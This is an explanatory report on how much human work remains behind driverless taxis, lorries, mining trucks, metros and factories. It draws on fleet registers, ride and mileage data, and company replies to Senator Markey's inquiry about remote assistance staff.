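# How far driverless vehicles, mines and factories run without human intervention: the evidence from deployment

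## What it means for a machine to work without human intervention

Driverless taxis, driverless mining trucks and highly automated factories run for hours or days at a time with no person at the controls. The taxis carry paying passengers in cities in China and the United States. Mining companies run haul trucks with empty cabs, and some manufacturers practise lights-out production, running a plant for a stated period with no workers on the production floor. In all three, people still answer questions the software cannot settle, retrieve stopped machines, clean and repair them, and decide where and when they may run. How much human work is left depends a good deal on which of these tasks one counts, and operators, regulators and researchers count different ones.

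### The people behind one taxi ride

Before a driverless taxi from Waymo picks up a passenger in San Francisco, mappers have surveyed the streets and engineers have trained and tested the driving software. Seven US developers described more of the workforce in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, in a file that opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, service staff who get the cars ready for passengers, security guards, depot supervisors, and professional drivers who check the software on the road. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a worker about the mess passengers leave on the back seat, and Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, reported that former ride-hailing drivers now clean and service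 the cars.

Halfway through the trip, the car comes to a street that a construction crew has closed without notice. It stops and sends a request to an operations centre, where a worker looks at the camera images and suggests a way round. The software checks that the suggestion is safe before the car drives on. If no suggestion works, the car stays where it is and the company may send a field crew. Motional, another taxi developer, describes this sequence in its own letter to Markey. Strangers can also become involved. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi's door to ask a dozing passenger whether he was all right. When the car returns to the depot after the trip, someone cleans it.

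The passenger may well meet none of these people, and none of them drives the car.

### Levels, operating limits and the safe stop

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016, starts from the driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, all in real time. Choosing the destination and departure time are not part of the task.

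At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, while the driver watches the road. In the plain-language explanation in *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. From Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set limits. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is the response when something breaks or the vehicle reaches its limits. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the ADS brings the vehicle to safety by itself, and anyone inside is a passenger. A Level 5 system does the same as a Level 4 system, but without the set limits.

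The operating limits, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The operating limits matter more than the level for judging how hard a machine's job is. SAE points out that airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder problem. Companies also set limits for commercial reasons, so a small service area doesn't necessarily mean the technology is weak.

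An ADS that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. This usually means stopping out of traffic, but SAE also accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path if the fault or the surroundings allow nothing better. A taxi stopped in a live lane may therefore have done what its design requires. But Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants driverless cars barred from stopping in active bus lanes, after two episodes in which they blocked traffic. His complaint is about the delay to other road users, which SAE's definition does not address. Wherever the vehicle stops, somebody still has to get it moving again.

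SAE states that manufacturers assign levels and nobody measures them. A level records what the manufacturer intends the system to do, which no practicable set of tests can verify. A prototype intended for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to take over. The level describes who is supposed to do what but does not measure how often people step in. SAE also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication for important functions. It prefers "cooperative" for systems that do.

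### From remote driving to permission

A driver's job includes much besides driving, and removing the driver splits up that work. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston of George Washington University concluded in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (2023) that automation had transformed the operator's role without eliminating it. Their later study, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026), drew on occupation data, direct observation, interviews and archives. According to Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, the study found that some tasks spread across several roles, others merge into one new or larger job, and further jobs are created to support the automated system. Salvador also reports a 2024 cost model by Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and Helveston, in which robotaxis cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%, leaving 24% to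 43% of them. That range depends on assumed staffing levels.

The tasks people still do can be ranked by how directly they control the machine. The most direct is remote driving, in which a person elsewhere controls steering, braking or speed in real time. SAE does not count this as automation, but it can happen in a Level 4 fleet, for instance when a remote driver returns a faulty delivery vehicle to its yard. Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

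In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a path, and the ADS keeps control of the motion. In SAE's example, a car has stopped for a large object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. Remote assistance differs from remote driving in who performs the driving task at that moment. This affects how a system is classified, because one that relies even occasionally on a remote person for the fallback is Level 3 by definition. Operators therefore have a motive to insist that their staff only advise. But the distinction also matters in practice. A moving vehicle loses its driver if a remote driver's connection drops, whereas one of Aurora's driverless trucks should pull safely off the freeway if an adviser fails to answer, according to Interiano. Advice can still be decisive, as in SAE's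 example, where the rest of the trip depended on the worker's judgement.

Continuous monitoring means watching machines without waiting for a request. It is less direct than assistance, since the watcher may not intervene all day, but it may well cost more, because there could be one watcher for every machine even when no interventions are logged. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* uses a different scheme, which sorts the work into operation, supervision, decision, response, standby and maintenance, each either on site or remote. Standby is worth listing separately because a worker who waits all shift without being called is still paid but does not appear in any intervention record.

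Field recovery sends a person to a stopped machine to move, restart or repair it. Maintenance is the remaining routine work, including charging and cleaning, which continues whether or not anything has failed. Design and permission are the furthest removed from the machine's operation. Engineers retrain the software, reviewers approve each release, and public officials decide what may run where. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from an association of North American city transport officials, describes cities pulling staff off other projects to deal with robotaxis. Decisions at this distance can also affect the most machines at once, as when a manager suspends service across a city before a storm.

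An intervention is any human act that changes what a running machine does, so an intervention rate is hard to interpret without knowing which acts it counts. Each form of human involvement needs its own unit of measurement.

| Form of involvement | What to count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Minutes or miles under human control, as a share of all driving | Staff who stand ready to drive and never do |
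| Remote assistance | Requests, answers, and answers that changed the vehicle's plan, each per 1,000 miles | What would have happened with no answer |
| Continuous monitoring | Hours of watching per machine-hour, or the supervision ratio (machines in service for each remote worker on duty) | Whether the watcher was paying attention |
| Field recovery | Visits per 1,000 miles or operating hours, and minutes until restart | Machines that police or bystanders moved |
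| Maintenance | Labour hours per operating hour | Labour at outside suppliers |
| Design and permission | Staff per machine; releases and suspensions per year | Public officials' time; the share per machine also falls as a fleet grows |

The three counts for remote assistance can differ widely. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before a worker answers. Counting requests would therefore overstate the help the cars receive, while counting answers would leave out the workers Waymo employs to be available.

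### Which parts learn and which follow rules

Neural networks, software that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, handle part of the driving. Driving has four stages: perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (what it will do next), planning (which path to take) and control (the steering and braking that follow the path). In a modular design, each stage has its own software, some of it learned and some written by hand. In a pure end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images into steering commands.

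Waymo's cars, as described in the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), fall between the two. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser, into a set of objects and their properties. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead, this network can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route, even if the lane past the fire is clear. A third component uses both outputs to predict how other road users will behave and to generate a path. A separate validation layer checks the path before the car follows it.

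Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes two places where its driving system uses fixed knowledge. The validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that fails, although the layer also uses AI techniques and so combines learned and fixed parts. Detailed maps serve as a "prior", a starting picture of the street that live sensor data supplement. Because the maps already store the permanent layout, the onboard computer can use its processing capacity for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

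How much of a driving system to leave to machine learning is still disputed. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems adds risk, because even the best models hallucinate and a mistake on the road can't be undone by reloading. He is defending his company's product, but his engineering point has some force, because a system that lists the objects it has detected lets a checker or an investigator find out what it mistook for what. However, interfaces that people specify by hand can discard information, and Waymo itself has moved some way towards end-to-end learning. It has replaced many small modules with a few large models, passes learned representations between them and trains the whole chain together.

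Other machines depend much more on the fixed parts. Driverless mining trucks follow surveyed haul roads by satellite positioning, which works well under the open sky of a pit but poorly between tall buildings. A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed path on components that arrive in the same position every time. The early airport shuttles had no neural networks.

A long unattended run is evidence about the machine, site and staff together. Years of uneventful driverless haulage in a mine support confidence in surveyed roads, satellite positioning and the exclusion of the public, but give almost no reason to trust a neural network on a city street. A driverless taxi's record is more relevant to learned systems because neural networks do the perceiving, predicting and planning, but it also depends on a map, a validation layer and people on call. Isolating the networks' contribution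 would require knowing how often the validation layer rejected a path and how often a person supplied the answer. Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the first figure, and Waymo withheld the second from Markey as a trade secret.

### The evidence and its weak points

Seven kinds of evidence help show how far these machines run without human intervention. Fleet counts can mix vehicles in operation with vehicles that only have permission to operate. A US exemption allows up to 2,500 Zoox robotaxis a year, for example, but Salvador notes that this is not a forecast that Zoox will deploy that many. Companies choose what to release in their disclosures. Intervention records lack a common definition, and the shuttle operator May Mobility told Markey that the industry's figures are not comparable. Models of supervision assume failure rates, while experiments use volunteers at a simulator who know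 that nobody can get hurt. To draw conclusions from crash statistics, researchers need a fair human benchmark and, because the worst crashes are rare, data from a very large number of miles. Mine and factory studies tend to cover sites where automation went well enough for the owner to let researchers in. Accident investigations give the most detail, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they only begin after a failure.

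## How many machines run with nobody on board, and where

By the autumn of 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 driverless taxis in the United States, the Chinese developer Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis, and surface mines had 5,684 haul trucks that drove themselves or were equipped to. Such counts show that operation at scale is possible, but not how much human help each machine gets, because a thousand cars count the same whether they have a thousand remote watchers or ten. The counts also tend to include parked machines, test vehicles and cars that still carry an employee. Texas shows how much this matters, because the state's published register can be compared with other people's attempts to count the cars on the road.

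### Registered cars and working cars in Texas

Since 28 May 2026, when enforcement began, any company that runs automated vehicles commercially in Texas has needed an authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV, 2026). The conditions are fairly light. FOX 4's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists compliance with traffic law, a recording device, a driving system that meets federal law and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* adds insurance and a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. None of these conditions concerns how many staff support each car. The authorisation costs nothing and does not expire. It covers Level 4 and Level 5 operations, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, and Texas cities have no power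 to regulate the cars.

The first register, published that same week, listed 42 vehicles for Tesla and 577 for Waymo, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Amazon's Zoox, according to Parameter. By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla had just entered 200 Cybercabs, its purpose-built two-seater, in one afternoon. It entered another 285 on 26 November, bringing the Cybercabs alone to 1,107, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

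On the register, Tesla's Texas fleet grew 36-fold in under six months and overtook Waymo's, but many of its cars may not be in use. By Hale's count, riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. That count is rough because it misses cars that no enthusiast rode in and may include cars that have since left service. Still, in mid-November the public could ride a Cybercab only in Austin, and a video showed more than 50 of them in a Dallas car park. Two months earlier, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, had reported a week in which only eight Tesla robotaxis were active in Austin.

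Distance driven is harder to inflate than vehicle registrations. Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without a safety monitor, an employee who rides along to stop the car or take over. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) puts the total in late July at 380,000. Waymo's cars were already driving more than four million miles a week in February, according to the company's own *Advice, not control* (2026). At that rate, they would cover Tesla's total in about two days.

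It is a little hard to tell when Tesla's monitors left the cars. As late as 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only signs that the Austin fleet was running without them. IT之家 reported that Tesla's Model Y taxis in Dallas have run around the clock since 11 November with no safety operator in the driver's seat. A monitor could still have been on board, because Tesla's original monitors in Austin sat in the front passenger seat. Tesla's safety report is clearer and gives 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October.

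Waymo also has more cars registered than in service. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet at the start of September, which lists over 300 cars in Austin, 100 in Dallas, over 50 in Houston and some dozens in San Antonio. The total is roughly 500, compared with 1,321 on the register eleven weeks later. Waymo was adding cars quickly, so growth may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

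### Waymo's rides, roads and weather

Waymo reported a national fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February, providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Bloomberg's city figures add up to at least 3,800 in September. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa that month, which brought it to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas. City totals differ by one or two between sources, partly because some count San José separately from San Francisco. According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The first target would have required the fleet to double in ten weeks.

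The best ride figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which makes operators file data every quarter. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. Herger's national estimate of about 4 million rides a month looks too high. It starts from 1.4 million rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, which would leave few of the state's rides for the 900 or more cars in Los Angeles. Scaling up the California total by fleet size gives about 2.8 million rides a month nationally, or 640,000 a week, if cars elsewhere are as busy.

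Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 47.9% of them with nobody aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet growing faster than demand and cars moving into position for new territory. An empty taxi meets the same traffic as a full one, so these miles test the driving as well as any others. But the total mileage overstates how much taxi work the fleet does, because it is nearly twice the distance driven with riders.

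The driverless services operate in small areas. The service zones in Bloomberg's breakdown total about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island. They range from 350 square miles in Phoenix, and a little less around San Francisco, to 50 in Tampa, San Diego, Dallas and Houston. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 more across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo has permission to operate in a much larger area than it serves. After the California commission approved an expansion in August, the area in Waymo's filing grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18. The commission redacts trips per tract, so the filing doesn't show where in those counties people have taken rides.

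The limits can also tighten. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began returning them at the end of July. Rides in California dipped that summer, but the fleet kept growing, so its size did not reflect that the cars were doing an easier job. Weather is another limit, and a car may not detect when conditions have become too bad for it. In April a Waymo car in Texas drove into flood water, one of two incidents described in ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles. Its fleet stood at 3,000 in February and 3,800 in September, so the recall must have covered nearly every car it had.

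### Zoox and the Chinese operators

Zoox builds a taxi with no steering wheel, which US safety standards do not ordinarily allow. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 federal regulators cleared Zoox to charge for rides once it also has state and local approval. The article gives the cap as 2,500 vehicles over two years, whereas Salvador gave it as 2,500 a year. Either figure is far more than Zoox has put on the road in Texas. The company has offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025 and says that over half a million people have ridden in its vehicles. Without a steering wheel, no employee can be on board ready to steer, as one could be in Tesla's Model Ys, although one could still ride along with a stop button.

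Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, may be the hardest large operation to measure. It had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That is 21 million miles, well short of Waymo's total for California alone. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from one quarter to the next. But 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, criticizes Baidu for disclosing neither its fleet size nor the orders per car. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the Shenzhen increase came from busier cars or more cars.

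Baidu does not run a driverless service in all 30 cities. In Dubai it runs commercial rides with nobody on board and doubled its fleet during the quarter. It tests driverless cars on Hong Kong's airport island. In London its trial cars carry safety staff, and Baidu and its partner Lyft hope to do without them during 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Wuhan, its showcase, had fully driverless commercial rides from August 2022, but Baidu stopped taking orders across the city after many cars halted at once in late March 2026. In November local officials told residents that Baidu was running road tests in one district to prepare for a return in stages.

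Pony AI's third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. All three of the company's current models run commercially with nobody on board. Its connected service area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Waymo's San Francisco zone, and it serves Shenzhen's airport without drivers. It has carried invited passengers without a driver in Zagreb since September and has reached road tests in Manchester. The filing doesn't break down the 2,768 by these stages.

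WeRide, its closest rival, had over 1,800 vehicles in more than 60 cities across 13 countries at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). That is an average of about 30 vehicles per city, which suggests that many of the sites are small. 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) reports that both companies are expanding fast and still losing money. Their fleet sizes therefore reflect investor funding as well as passenger demand.

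| Operator | Latest count | Rides with nobody on board | Earlier stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 to 4,500 in October 2026 | 15 US metropolitan areas | Preparing about a dozen more cities |
| Tesla | 1,507 on the Texas register on 17 November, with more since | Austin, Dallas | Cybercabs waiting in Dallas |
| Zoox | 35 on the Texas register in May | Las Vegas and San Francisco, free of charge | State and local approval for paid rides |
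| Baidu | Not public | Shenzhen and Dubai, among others | London with staff on board; Wuhan and Hong Kong tests |
| Pony AI | 2,768 on 30 September | Shenzhen and Guangzhou, among others | Zagreb with invited riders; Manchester tests |
| WeRide | Over 1,800 on 31 July | Not separated in the count | Not separated in the count |

### Road freight

Driverless lorries are at an earlier stage, and it is easy to mistake a launch for a fleet. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which built the trucks, asked it to. Aurora maintained that the observer did not drive, so by its account the trips still counted as driverless if the test was who did the driving, but not if the cab had to be empty. Kodiak, another US developer, started in easier conditions, with trucks that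 carry sand to oil wells on private roads in West Texas. Those roads have far less traffic than an interstate, so a combined count of the two companies' trucks would not be very informative.

In China, Pony AI reports that it is deploying heavy trucks at Jiangmen and at Mawan in Shenzhen, but regular commercial service is still only planned. It also reports that a light truck designed to run with nobody on board has entered production, and that logistics companies in China's largest cities are receiving the first ones. This is evidence that driverless road freight exists and is growing, but it is much weaker than the evidence for taxis, where one regulator alone has records of more than four million driverless rides in a quarter.

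### Mines

The largest count comes from mining. The market research company GlobalData tracked 5,684 autonomous haul trucks on surface mines in July 2026, up from 3,832 a year earlier and 2,080 the year before that (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026). When Mining Technology published the 2025 figures, it expected close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, but the count passed that level more than four years early.

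Nearly all the recent growth in driverless mining trucks has been in China, which had 562 in 2024, 2,090 in 2025 and 3,843 in 2026. The total for all other countries rose from 1,742 in 2025 to 1,841 in 2026, or about 6%. Australia, where BHP and Rio Tinto each run several hundred, had 1,024 trucks in 2025. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420, more than all of Canada. Because so much of the growth is in China, Australia's long record may not be a good guide to how the newer fleets perform.

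GlobalData's total of 5,684 combines trucks "running autonomously" with trucks that are "autonomous-ready", which have the equipment to drive themselves but may still have a driver. The number hauling with empty cabs is therefore lower, by an unknown amount. Mining Technology described the 2025 total as trucks "in operation". If that total excluded autonomous-ready trucks, some of the past year's growth comes from a change in definition.

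Suppliers' totals also leave out who is on board, and when and where the machines run. EACON, a Chinese company that converts ordinary haul trucks, says it has automated more than 2,500 of them across 30 projects. International Mining's *EACON AHS equipped HD1500 fleet begins day shift ops in WA* (2026) gives these details for one of those projects, at a gold mine near Kalgoorlie in Western Australia. Six converted Komatsu trucks now work in the active pit there with no safety drivers, but only on the day shift. Before they started, the company and the mine spent over five months on the radio network, the servers, risk assessments, new working procedures and the zone set aside for driverless trucks.

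### Metro lines and factories

Railways can count unstaffed trains more clearly because their engineers grade each metro line by what its staff do. In the top grade, unattended train operation, trains routinely run with no employee aboard. Lille has had such a line since 1983. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway also drive themselves, but the line is one grade lower because a member of staff travels on each train and looks after the doors. There is no equivalent separate grade for a robotaxi with a monitor in the passenger seat. Metro lines could run unattended decades ago because their track is closed to the public, like the enclosed courses used by airport shuttles. Trains also do not steer, and fixed signalling rules keep them apart.

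No comparable count exists for factories. The usual statistic is the International Federation of Robotics' count of new industrial robots, which has exceeded half a million a year for several years. The federation defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable arm or similar manipulator with at least three axes of movement, whether or not people work near it. Its count therefore includes both a welding robot on a crowded car assembly line and an identical robot in a hall that runs all night with nobody present. The federation's figure for robots in operation is largely an estimate, which assumes that each one is taken out of service after about twelve years. A conventional machine tool that cuts metal unattended every weekend may not appear in these figures, because it doesn't meet the definition of a robot. Measuring unattended production would require records of the hours when machines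 kept working on each empty production floor, and no international body collects them.

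## What companies disclose about their remote staff

Counts of driverless vehicles leave out the remote staff who support them. In the United States, the fullest public account of these staff comes from an inquiry by Senator Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent fourteen questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked what a remote worker may do to a vehicle, how often vehicles request help, how often the help changes the vehicle's plan, where the workers are, how long signals take to reach them, and what ratio of workers to vehicles each company's policies set. All seven had replied by 26 March. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) combines their letters with further answers the companies gave his staff in March.

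### The question nobody answered

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information. Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets at the end of its letter. Nuro argued that a detailed public reply could create security vulnerabilities, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional described how the mix of situations that prompt requests for help had changed but didn't give a number, and Zoox explained its procedures but didn't give a rate.

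Markey asked the companies about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Zoox referred him to its federal crash reports, whose narratives it makes public. Aurora replied that its staff do not operate the trucks, which doesn't settle whether their advice has ever contributed to a crash. Markey also asked for any policy on the ratio of workers to vehicles, but no company supplied one.

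These refusals are weak evidence that the raw numbers would be awkward to explain, perhaps because they include a great many trivial requests. Waymo publishes detailed crash statistics, which reflect well on it, and a low request rate would presumably be good publicity too. The evidence is weak because companies don't have to answer a senator's letter, and a competitor could learn something from a request rate.

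### What the workers may do

The companies were more open about the limits on what their remote staff may do. Only Tesla reported that its remote workers may drive the vehicles. The table lists the most direct staff action each company described and the signal delays, some of which the companies disclosed only in the March follow-up.

| Company | Most direct action open to remote staff | Where they work | One-way signal delay |
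|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggesting or approving a driving choice | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approving a plan or suggesting a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Driving at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
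| Waymo | Advice, plus a 2 mph prompt that it has used only in training | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assessing the scene or suggesting a path | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Tesla says in its letter that its remote workers can talk to riders, lock or unlock the doors, reboot systems, change the destination and nudge the car a short way forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, a worker may take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, provided the ADS grants access, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla's reason is that a stranded car can then move at once, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. A company that rules out remote driving may need more human labour to clear a stuck vehicle, because it has to send somebody.

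Waymo described a narrower tool. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained worker in the US could prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo also told Markey that it has nobody who can start driving a car remotely. These statements are consistent only if prompting a car to creep forward doesn't count as driving. For now this is mostly a matter of definition, because Waymo had never used the tool on a real trip.

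"Advice" also covers a range of powers. At May Mobility, the vehicle can propose a driving choice outside its pre-approved behaviour, and a remote worker may approve it. The worker never operates the controls, but the approval lets the vehicle do something it otherwise would not.

Shifts and training also vary by company. Aurora's remote staff work twelve-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility's work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Most of May Mobility's remote staff finish at six in the evening, which suggests that its driverless vehicles run mainly by day. Motional trains its remote staff for about 60 days, and Waymo retrains its staff every six months.

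### One request, from question to answer

When a Waymo car finds a lorry unloading across most of a narrow street, its automated driving system can ask a remote worker for more context, even when it could confidently proceed. Software matches the request with an available worker certified for that type of task. Simple tasks include checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean. Suggesting a path around an obstacle requires a higher certificate.

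The worker looks at the scene and enters an answer. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" but gives no figure. Meanwhile the ADS keeps driving, or keeps the car stationary, and continues trying to resolve the question itself. Waymo told Markey that the ADS usually succeeds before the worker replies. If the lorry pulls away, for example, the car can carry on.

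If an answer arrives, the ADS checks it against what the sensors are detecting and may follow it, delay it or reject it. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a worker suggested a route just as a cyclist was about to enter it. The car waited for the road to clear, then backed up to make space. The worker then proposed that the car rejoin the road, and it did.

The worker then returns to a common pool and may next help a car in another city. Harder cases go to Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members all work in the US. They deal with collisions, talk to police and riders, and arrange towing. If the connection fails at any stage, the car is designed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

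In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote support system and spent several days at an operations centre. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's own account alone, but an audit of training and procedures can't establish how often the cars need help.

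### Staff abroad and signal delay

About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, according to the company's letter. The day after Markey sent his questions, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company used remote staff overseas, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Markey (2026). No other company in the inquiry has remote staff abroad. The Philippine workers need a local driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them on American road rules. Markey, a Democrat, objects that they never had to pass an American driving test. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a Republican congressman, Buddy Carter, separately asked the Transportation Department to investigate.

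The two sides also disagree about delay. Waymo argued that network routes matter more than physical distance, since its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The Office of Senator Markey replied that the delay is two-thirds longer for overseas staff than for domestic staff. Both are right about the numbers, but the difference matters little for the work that Waymo describes. At 30 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds. If the worker takes five seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car could travel 67 metres in that time, whichever country the worker is in. Delay matters much more when a person is steering in real time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no equivalent threshold for giving advice.

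A remote worker relying on old information can still give bad advice, and the safeguard is the car's own check of that advice. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore a dangerous suggestion. His office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

Markey also worries about sabotage. In announcing the inquiry, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre could gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo says its tools in the Philippines would not allow this, because staff there can only give advice and the 2 mph prompt is reserved for US staff. An intruder could presumably still send bad advice to many cars at once, and the outcome would again depend on how well each car checks it.

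### Seventy workers and 3,000 cars

Waymo was the only company to report how many remote workers it has on duty. In *Advice, not control*, it put the number at about 70 worldwide at any given time in February 2026, including the Event Response Team. Its fleet then had 3,000 vehicles, and each week they drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. In its letter to Markey, sent the same day as *Advice, not control*, Waymo treated its ratio of workers to vehicles as a trade secret, but these figures imply roughly one worker on duty for every 43 vehicles in the fleet.

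| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per worker on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | About 43 |
| Worker-hours a week | 70 × 24 × 7 | 11,760 |
| Miles per worker-hour | 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 | About 340 |
| Worker-minutes per ride | 11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 | About 1.8 |

If the figures are accurate, people can't be secretly driving the cars from a distance. Seventy people driving one car each around the clock would have to average 340 mph to cover four million miles a week. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) refers to a "small army" of human overseers. Waymo had 70 on duty at a time, though keeping that many at work around the clock takes nearly 300 full-time employees on 40-hour weeks.

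The supervision ratio of 43 to one counts all 3,000 cars in service, including some that were charging, parked or in the workshop, so each worker looked after fewer than 43 moving cars. *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a California bill, notes that it was unclear how many cars were operating at any one time. The mileage allows an estimate. If a car on the road averages 15 mph, including stops at traffic lights, then 340 miles per worker-hour corresponds to about 23 moving cars per worker. At 20 mph it would be 17. The ratio of moving cars to workers was therefore probably around half the reported 43 to one.

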